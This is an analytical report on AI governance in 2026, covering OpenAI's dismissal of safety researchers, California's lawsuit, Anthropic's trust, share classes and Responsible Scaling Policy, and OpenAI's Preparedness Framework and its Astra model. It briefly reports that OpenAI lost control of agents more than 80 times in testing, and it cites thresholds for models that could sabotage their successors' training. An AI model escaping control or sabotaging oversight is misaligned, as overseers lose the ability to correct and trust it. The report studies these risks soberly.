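OpenAI said the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. OpenAI also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), but it did not disclose the specific violations.

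The three give different accounts. Korbak reported that OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that he lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

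On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other groups with safety duties. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking information to the press and argued that the abrupt dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the episode to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. OpenAI denied retaliating against them and told NPR that it had not abandoned its safety commitment (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

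Later events count against the fear about METR. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company to assess its models and safeguards. The arrangements include a secure workspace on site, rules for talking to employees and a process for resolving disputes. They may give outside assessors a more reliable basis for their work than personal contacts did. There is still too little public evidence to decide whether OpenAI treated the three fairly.

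The dispute matters to the committee whichever account is true. Its members depend on employees and outside evaluators to learn of problems that management has missed or played down. If the three were punished for candour, their colleagues will be slower to speak up. If they did break the rules, cautious employees may keep quiet because they can't tell where the line is, especially while OpenAI withholds the details.

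An earlier dispute concerned access to the board itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed, said that he received an official warning for giving the directors a memo about weak security. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, quotes his account, which gives only his side. The California agreement does not give employees a protected way to contact the committee. Adding one would be easy, and it would also protect confidential information, since an employee who can safely go to Kolter has less reason to go to a newspaper.

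### The critics, the regulators and the lawsuit

Not For Private Gain takes a mixed view of the 2025 settlement. It considers the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission because the nonprofit gave up control of the whole business. But it also calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal, and the committee's approval right the most important gain. A year later, it complained mainly that OpenAI showed too little evidence of using what the attorneys general had preserved.

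EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, asked the state to make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to an independent organisation. It cited Blue Cross of California, a health insurer whose conversion in the 1990s sent more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Independent foundations would have shared no directors with OpenAI, but they would have had money and no way to stop a release unless they also received the special stock and the committee's contract. The attorneys general preserved the committee's power to stop releases and accepted the conflict of interest that came with shared directors.

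Jennings defended the resulting structure, saying it "requires primacy for safety and security". The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) also presents the concessions as ensuring that OpenAI will prioritise safety, and Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on the company. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told CalMatters that the terms envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee, but that much would depend on its members and their relationship to OpenAI.

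On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI and the nonprofit meant to oversee it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to adequately monitor tests of models it knew were dangerous. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports.

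OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

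Bonta based the case on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which apply to any company, rather than on the 2025 agreement. Those laws have clearer remedies. The agreement lists no penalties, and a claim under paragraph 8 would require proof of what directors had in mind. Regular meetings under the agreement were supposed to give Bonta's office timely information, but he still resorted to subpoenas. He alleges that OpenAI answered them with little more than public material and redacted messages.

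The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though the court could count violations in other ways. The penalty matters less than the orders Bonta seeks, which would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. Such orders could cover the testing of unreleased models, over which the committee's power is unclear from the published terms.

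## The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board

Anthropic gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the right to elect most of its directors, rather than power over certain decisions, which is what OpenAI gave its committee. The trust was set up in 2023, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its certificate of incorporation states that its purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

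Anthropic explained in 2023 that directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the public interest but answer only to stockholders. Unlike customers and suppliers, people who might suffer in a catastrophe involving the company's models cannot bargain with it. Anthropic therefore created a trust that votes as a stockholder but has no financial interest in the company's profits.

### From a clause in 2021 to a majority in 2026

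The trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in the documents for a 2021 investment round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023. Before then, Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design and searched for trustees. Leaving the details for later did little harm, because the founders had already decided which body would act and roughly when.

The trust has seats for five trustees and holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove a set number of directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust is legally a purpose trust, which trustees run to achieve an aim instead of to benefit named people. It would elect one of five directors at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised enough money. Anthropic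 wanted a gradual start so that it could correct an untested structure, and because it thought young companies work best with few people to consult.

The trust was slow to use its full power. The last stage of that power took effect in November 2024, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a page on Longterm Wiki, an online reference whose software checks claims against company documents. But the trust's appointees did not become a majority until 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, to what was by then a seven-seat board.

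In May another director, Jay Kreps, resigned from one of the trust's four seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. The trust's directors had therefore been a majority of the sitting board for only a few weeks before they became three of its six members.

Class T stock also entitles the trust to advance notice of certain major actions. According to loops, these include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the sale of most of the company's shares. The trust can't veto these actions, but the notice gives it time to raise objections with the directors it elected.

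### Changing the trust without the trustees

Anthropic did not want investors to be able to dissolve the trust the first time it cost them money, but it also expected to have made some mistakes in the design. Morley and colleagues describe three ways of making important changes. The trustees can agree on a change with the stockholders. Until the trustees gained the right to elect most of the board, they could also agree on one with the directors. After that, they would have been negotiating with people they had chosen. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent.

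Anthropic calls the last route a "failsafe". It protects investors if the trustees misuse their power, but investors could also use it against trustees who are doing their job well. The size of the supermajority therefore determines much of the trust's independence.

The required supermajority rises over time. Anthropic argues that experience should reduce the need for corrections, while more powerful models make it more important that nobody can easily remove the trust. Collingridge similarly advised keeping early choices correctable, but Anthropic decided in advance when correction should become harder.

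Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the lawyers' account gave the percentages, so early critics couldn't tell how strong the protection was. Some worried that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might reach the threshold together. Longterm Wiki later traced two figures to an earlier version of the certificate. The threshold was 75% of the voting power until November 2025, when it rose to 85%. Longterm Wiki adds that the 75% rule had an alternative based on majorities of the founders' and preferred stock. Holders of just over 25% of the votes could protect the trust from a 75% vote, and just over 15% was enough to protect it from an 85% vote.

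If those dates are right, the threshold rose five months before the trust's directors first formed a majority, so stockholders lost some of their ability to correct the arrangement before anyone had seen how it worked with that majority in place. Raising the threshold after, say, two years of a trust-elected majority would have fit the argument about experience better than raising it on a fixed date.

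The 85% figure may no longer apply. Anthropic amended its certificate in September 2026, and loops found nothing in the new version that would let other stockholders override the trust. The certificate allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. loops infers that any way of dismantling the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

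The founders' new voting power, described below, would greatly affect who could reach such a threshold if their special share counted toward it. Suppose there were 1,000 votes, 501 from the special share and 499 from ordinary shares. To reach 85%, the founders would need another 349 votes, or 70% of the ordinary ones. To reach 75%, they would need only 249, about half. The other stockholders could not reach either threshold without the founders, even if they all agreed.

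### What the share offering changed

Anthropic completed its initial public offering on 20 November 2026, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). The structure appears in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. There are five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial rights |
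|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | At most 49.9% of general votes while Class F exists | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, from a single share | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

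The trust chooses four of the seven directors. Stockholders elect the other three in general votes, and the founders have enough votes to choose all three. Before the offering, common stockholders elected two directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, while investors with preferred stock elected a third. Anthropic said in 2023 that a seat for investors would represent their views on the board "into the future". Investors can still vote on that seat, but the founders can now outvote them.

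Public investors have little say while the founders agree. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

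The founders' votes don't depend on how much of Anthropic they own. By Lichtenberg's figures, each of the seven holds about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If they do, they will own about 2% between them and still control 50.1% of the general votes. The arrangement means that a fall in the share price would cost them less than it would cost the investors they outvote.

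Putting business partners in a non-voting class addresses the early fear about Amazon and Google as far as votes are concerned, but it doesn't remove their other influence. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock around the offering, and that an agreement under which Anthropic can request up to $10 billion more remains subject to conditions. A company that depends on a supplier for money and computing power has reason to listen to it.

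Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and need not have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust was meant to make the board more independent of investors, but it has allowed the board to be less independent of management in this one respect.

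### Four votes against three

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in ten days. Testers have found that its safeguards against helping with biological weapons fail in 6 of 200 attempts, and every trustee wants the company to wait until they are fixed. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, and they choose to release the model on schedule.

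The trustees can give advice on the release but have no vote on it. One of the directors they elected proposes that the board order a delay. In the table, the motion needs a majority of the votes cast, and the three directors elected by the founders always vote against it.

| What happens | For delay | For release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four of the trust's directors vote for delay | 4 | 3 | Anthropic waits |
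| One of the four thinks the risk is acceptable | 3 | 4 | The model ships |
| The trust removes that director and the seat stays empty | 3 | 3 | The motion fails and the model ships |
| The trust fills the seat at once with a supporter of delay | 4 | 3 | Anthropic waits |
| An employee vote keeps that nominee out, and a supporter of release takes the seat | 3 | 4 | The model ships |

A tie favours release because the motion is to stop something management has already decided to do. Requiring the board's approval would normally mean that a tie blocks release, as it did at Larkfield. But according to loops, the certificate in force in early October let the chief executive break ties, provided he was a director without a conflict of interest.

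The last row depends on how Anthropic's employee stock works. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that employees would have tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If employees can decide even one of the trust's four nominations, the trust's majority depends on their support as well as on its own stock.

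This could help or hurt safety. Anthropic's employees know its models better than the trustees do, and many might side with a cautious director. But they may own shares whose value depends on the release. They also work for the managers who want the release, which could affect an open vote more than a secret one.

Even without an employee vote, ten days is very little time to change a board. The trustees would first have to agree. The trust had only four members in October, so they could split two to two, and the published accounts don't include the number of votes needed to remove a director. They would then need a successor willing to join the board and vote on a contested release within days. The trust took at least four months to fill its last vacancy, though it might move faster in an emergency.

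The new director would also be free to disagree with the trustees, because directors owe their duties to the company. The trustees can look for candidates who take catastrophic risks seriously, but they can't order a director to vote for a delay.

Press accounts sometimes describe the trust's power more broadly. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German translation by Bilanz, says the trust can block important decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. Both descriptions can be correct only if blocking a decision means persuading or replacing the directors before it takes effect. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, can halt a release without replacing anyone.

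Anthropic designed the trust to deal with long-range issues and extreme events, not to review individual releases. It expected the trust, for instance, to give managers a reason to test future models carefully instead of racing to be first. On that view, the trust affects decisions well before a dispute, because directors who know the trustees can remove them will ask about safeguards, and a chief executive who expects those questions will fix the safeguards.

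That argument is plausible for problems that develop slowly and that directors hear about. It is weaker for a sudden discovery shortly before a release, or for an internal test that goes wrong before anyone has told the board. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, which consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, when Reuters reported on it in October. By loops' account, the trust fills both of their seats. Giving those two the right to halt a release for 30 days would bring the trust's influence much closer to the decision without requiring the trust to run the company.

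### Outside reviews under a policy that the board can change

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust further powers through its safety policy. The trust can request an outside review of the company's regular reports on its models' risks, and it approves the choice of reviewers. The company must also brief the trust regularly on safety.

These powers help because the trustees have other work. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and another trustee, Richard Fontaine, runs a national security think tank. They can't test a frontier model in their spare time, but a specialist reviewer can do it for them, and the trust's approval of the reviewer makes it harder for management to choose a lenient one.

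Under the agreement that Morley and colleagues describe, the trustees could already request any information or resources they reasonably needed for the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data or when the cost of meeting a request would far outweigh the benefit. The April changes add regular briefings, so the trustees can learn about problems they would not have known to ask about.

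A review may still come too late. Suppose the trust requests a review of an Anthropic risk report on 10 March and the reviewers finish on 20 April. If the company releases a new model on 1 April, customers will have used it for 19 days before the trustees read the findings. The power to request a review doesn't by itself let the trust delay the release until the review is finished. A critical review also wouldn't bind the chief executive, although it would give the directors better grounds to intervene.

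The review powers are also easier to remove than the trust's right to elect directors. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trustees, who can object but cannot block the change. The company revised the policy several times in 2026. The board could abolish outside reviews if one of the trust's four directors voted with the founders' three.

Changing a certificate of incorporation is harder. Under Delaware law, the board and holders of a majority of the voting stock must normally approve the change, and a class of stock whose special rights would suffer votes separately. If the certificate gave Class T stock the right to request reviews, Anthropic would normally need the trust's agreement to remove that right. The trust's access to information would then have the same kind of protection as its power to elect directors.

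Anthropic amended its certificate in September, and the offering two months later required new terms to create the founders' and employees' stock. Such changes can happen quickly when everyone whose consent is needed wants them. The certificate gives the trust more protection because the trust's consent may also be needed, however quickly the others agree.

Beginning with a policy made sense because nobody knew in April how long a useful review would take, what reviewers would need to see, or how often the trust would ask for one. Writing untested details into the certificate could have made mistakes hard to correct. Anthropic could keep the procedures in the policy and put only the basic right in the certificate, with a sentence such as "the trust may commission an independent review of any report on catastrophic risk". The number of days and the confidentiality rules could then change without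 putting the right at risk.

The trust does have one informal protection. It elects most of the directors who approve the policy, so directors who stripped it of its powers would risk losing their seats. This protection is strongest when all four of the board seats it fills are occupied. With one empty, the other three directors it elected can't block a change by themselves if the chief executive can break a tie.

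### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. The trustees in office choose later ones, but must consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Morley and colleagues compare this to the board of a hospital. The main advantage is that neither the founders nor investors can fill the trust with allies by winning a stockholder vote. The drawback is that a group that picks its own successors can drift from its original purpose with nobody outside able to correct it.

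All the original trustees except Shah have left since 2023. The first group included Paul Christiano, who has since joined OpenAI's safety committee. In October 2026 the four trustees were Shah, Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. They have experience of large institutions and of science, but none of them comes from AI safety research. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' experience may be enough for choosing directors, which depends on judging people, but they would need more technical knowledge or good advisers to decide which outside reviewer understands a new kind of risk.

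Trustees serve one-year terms. According to Morley and colleagues, the short terms ensure that trustees' peers re-evaluate them often. Short terms also make dissent risky. If a simple majority decides on renewal, three trustees who get on well with management could replace two dissenting colleagues within a year. Terms of four or five years would make each trustee more independent, but a poor appointment would last longer.

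Another concern is that a trustee with no financial stake in Anthropic can acquire one by later joining its staff. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee, but a waiting period like the one Thailand imposed on its constitutional drafters would make that prospect less tempting.

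The trustees answer mainly to the people they are supposed to balance. Because the trust is a purpose trust, it has no beneficiaries who can sue. Morley and colleagues write that the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The time requirement may keep out investors who buy shares only to attack the trust. But someone whose only interest is public safety cannot enforce the agreement, whereas California's attorney general can enforce the state's agreement with OpenAI.

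### An experiment with unpublished rules

Anthropic and its lawyers can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that they never presented the trust as a finished model. In 2023 Anthropic called it "an experiment" and declined to recommend it to other companies until it had seen the results. An untested body with irrevocable power could do serious damage if its members were incompetent or turned on the company. The supermajority route, short terms and consultation with management limit that danger, and they may have made the arrangement acceptable to investors.

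The defence would be stronger if outsiders could follow the experiment. loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that the trust appears to have joined. The voting agreement might restrict whom the trust can elect, or it might be harmless. The trust agreement might contain a waiting period for departing trustees and a sensible rule for breaking ties between trustees. Stockholders would also want to know how many stockholders it takes to abolish the trust. Protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to withhold these terms, since a competitor would gain little from reading them.

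Anthropic also didn't say in 2023 what would count as success or failure. A full board, a director removed for neglecting safety, or a release delayed after questions from the trust's directors could all be evidence. A quiet year is harder to interpret, because it may mean that managers take the trustees seriously or that the trustees ask for very little. Kolter's testimony about OpenAI's committee left a similar doubt.

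The founders' power also makes the early results harder to judge. While they run the company, choose three directors and control the general votes, a cautious decision may owe more to them than to the trust. Stokel-Walker asks who can say no when the mission and commercial pressure conflict. For now, the most reliable answer is probably the founders. That is reassuring if they remain committed to safety under the pressures of a listed company, but the trust was meant to let someone else act if they do not.

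The trust will matter more once most of the founders have gone. When their special share disappears, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL, so an investor who buys up Class A shares could not replace all the directors at one meeting. Class T stock does not expire, so the trust could then choose most of the board without facing a single group that controls the remaining votes. A vacancy or a careless appointment would harm the trust more than it does while the founders share its aims.

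## Safety frameworks that set thresholds first and safeguards later

OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trustees need a standard for judging their companies' decisions, and each company wrote that standard itself, in its safety framework. Both companies described the dangers of much more capable models early but put off writing the safeguards for those models. In early 2026, Anthropic came close to the levels for which it had not written safeguards, and replaced its policy. OpenAI reached such a level that summer, before publishing the update it had promised.

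### Anthropic's if-then policy of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when language models did little more than chat. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

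Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what protections models several generations away would need. The pause made this gap fairly safe, because Anthropic would have had to stop before reaching any level whose safeguards it had not yet defined. It had also committed to defining the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below, so the deadline depended on its own progress rather than on a date.

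The levels that Anthropic wrote out changed what it built. To meet the ASL-3 rules, it developed better classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first policy.

### From fixed tests to arguments

The first year exposed problems with precise rules. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit, a trivial delay. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and staff had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. It also decided for itself that the rules it had missed were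 too strict, so it extended the limit to six months and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates.

The same revision replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from each threshold. This gave Anthropic more discretion but also put the burden of proof on the company. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so staff can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. An extensive laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because stronger models exist by the time such studies end. If the rule had required proof of danger, Anthropic would not have had to add safeguards on this evidence. In such cases it has added them while still unsure of the risk.

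In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its deadline for defining tests for the next level, ASL-4, but kept the requirement to pause. Its reason, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in distinct groups. In place of the deadline, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds each time it moved to a new set of safeguards.

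Two months later, in the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the weapons threat would come mainly from large numbers of users getting around the model's restrictions, and very little from the few employees able to steal the model. That reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic settled part of what the safeguard required just as it had to start meeting it, when a company has the most reason to prefer a standard that is easy to meet.

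### The rewrite of February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the entire policy that set the threshold.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Ambiguous test results had weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act, and the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards it had sketched for the higher levels might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. For this, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. RAND's top security standard, SL5, is meant to stop priority operations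 by the most capable state hackers, and the report calls it "currently not possible".

The company could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily. It wrote that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and it openly changed its commitments instead.

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises the text that took effect on 8 July.

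| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | What every developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Neither using nor stealing the model makes individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replaces the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same, even for well-funded teams; probably security near RAND's SL4 |
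| Could sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors | Report on the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | The models won't carry out sabotage that lastingly raises the odds of a catastrophe |
| Automates AI research or dramatically speeds it up | Pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs, test the models' behaviour and commission an outside review | Protection holds against leading states and malicious insiders, and the models have no dangerous goals |

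For the first and third rows, Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard itself but doesn't guarantee it. It makes no such prediction for the second. For the fourth, it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but says it can't guarantee any level of safety on its own. Its commitments are therefore weakest for the capabilities it considers most dangerous, which it also left undefined in 2023.

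Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and publicly grades its own progress on them. The goals are not binding, but the company says it will try not to lower one merely because it has failed to reach it. By April 2026 it had achieved two goals by launching its planned security research projects and finishing an internal report on whether different rules for keeping data could improve its safeguards. Both achievements were easy to verify but give little indication of whether the models had become safer. Anthropic replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for carrying them out, which should be more informative.

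Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, in which it must explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if other developers' models are just as dangerous. Each report must also cover cases where Anthropic's safeguards departed from the last report's description, and decisions to start using powerful models internally between reports. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed. If staff start using such a model on 1 September and the company reaches that conclusion on 20 September, the analysis is due by 20 October, 49 days after use began.

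### What became of the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptably low. Version 3.4 has no unconditional equivalent. It requires delay in two situations. Both depend on what competitors are doing and involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

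| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Its commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all who have or will soon have one can make such an argument | Delay until its own precautions match theirs |
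| Two competitors are careful and a third is not | None |
| It can't tell how far along they are, or how careful | None |

In the last row, Anthropic can proceed when it is uncertain, whereas the October 2024 rule required more protection when it was uncertain about its own models. The last row may describe the usual situation, since laboratories keep much of their work secret, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either commitment applies. The third row resembles the race that OpenAI's founders feared when they wrote the stop-and-assist pledge.

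The definition of "highly capable" narrows the commitments further. A model that could help design a new pathogen but could not automate research would trigger neither delay. A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. Anthropic illustrates the second condition with a year in which computing power and efficiency each improve threefold, a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, two such years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

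Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace, because the same gain would have taken two years without them. The July text does not count this, because the overall pace has not risen. Anthropic excludes such cases because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady pace is no sign of that. However, AI could then do a very large part of the research without triggering either delay, as long as progress does not speed up and the company still needs some of its researchers.

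Anthropic replies that it remains free to stop at any time. It added a sentence saying so in April after readers asked, and it writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause even where the policy does not require one. The old promise had also never been tested at a level where it would have been very hard to keep, and a company under pressure might have met it by defining ASL-4 generously. Judged by the policy's text, though, the charge is largely right. Anthropic once had to stop if its safeguards were inadequate, but now it has to stop in only some of those cases and consider stopping in the others. If it trains its next model with safeguards that its own staff consider too weak, it will often not be in breach of the policy, even if critics consider the decision reckless.

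### Whether one company's pause would help

The main argument for the change concerns a collective action problem, where each party's best choice depends on what the others do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

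Whether a careful developer reduces total risk by pausing depends on how much the pause raises its rivals' risk. Suppose, for illustration, that its models carry a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe and those of two rivals carry 3% each, for a total of about 7%. Pausing removes the 1%, but the developer's customers and engineers may move to the rivals, which may also lose the benefit of its safety research. The pause still lowers the total if each rival's risk stays below 3.5%. At 3.3% each, the total falls to 6.6%, while at 3.7% each it rises to 7.4%.

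The argument may be correct, but it depends on an estimate of how much worse the world would be without the company. A developer is poorly placed to make that estimate about itself, especially when the alternative is giving up revenue. Its rivals can reason the same way, and if all three do, none of them stops, even though a joint pause would remove the whole 7%.

Anthropic's policy requires the board and the trust to approve a Risk Report at this point. When Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on this argument, the report must also compare Anthropic's precautions with those of competitors and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The approval requirement is the best-placed safeguard in version 3 because it requires a second opinion on the argument that could most easily be used to justify any decision. But the policy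 does not say who judges whether the argument played a major role, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could avoid the requirement by presenting a report as resting mainly on the model's benefits.

### OpenAI's promise of an update

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of danger. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, and it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release it.

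Executives make the decisions at OpenAI, as at Anthropic, and everyone on the Safety Advisory Group that advises them works for the company. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework still lacked safeguards for Critical models, but OpenAI intended to update it before any model reached that level and committed to reviewing it at least once a year.

By September 2026, OpenAI had not changed its Preparedness Framework for 17 months. The framework predated the company's restructuring, so it did not reflect the split between the nonprofit and the company, or the power of the nonprofit's committee to halt releases. A separate document, published in May, covers OpenAI's legal duties, but OpenAI says the framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

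Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded in July the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of testing its unreleased model Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It told the public the next day.

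| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July attack on Hugging Face | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and stopped research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical, and paused work on it that fell short of new security rules |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold, and promised to "evolve" the framework |
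| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Classified Astra as Critical, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | Said that it was still working on a framework for safety documentation during training |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that these pauses brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August, a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting for more secure computers, and OpenAI had moved safety research to the front of the queue. The company also had a reason to hurry. According to Axios, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters that day that OpenAI had to prepare for similar progress elsewhere.

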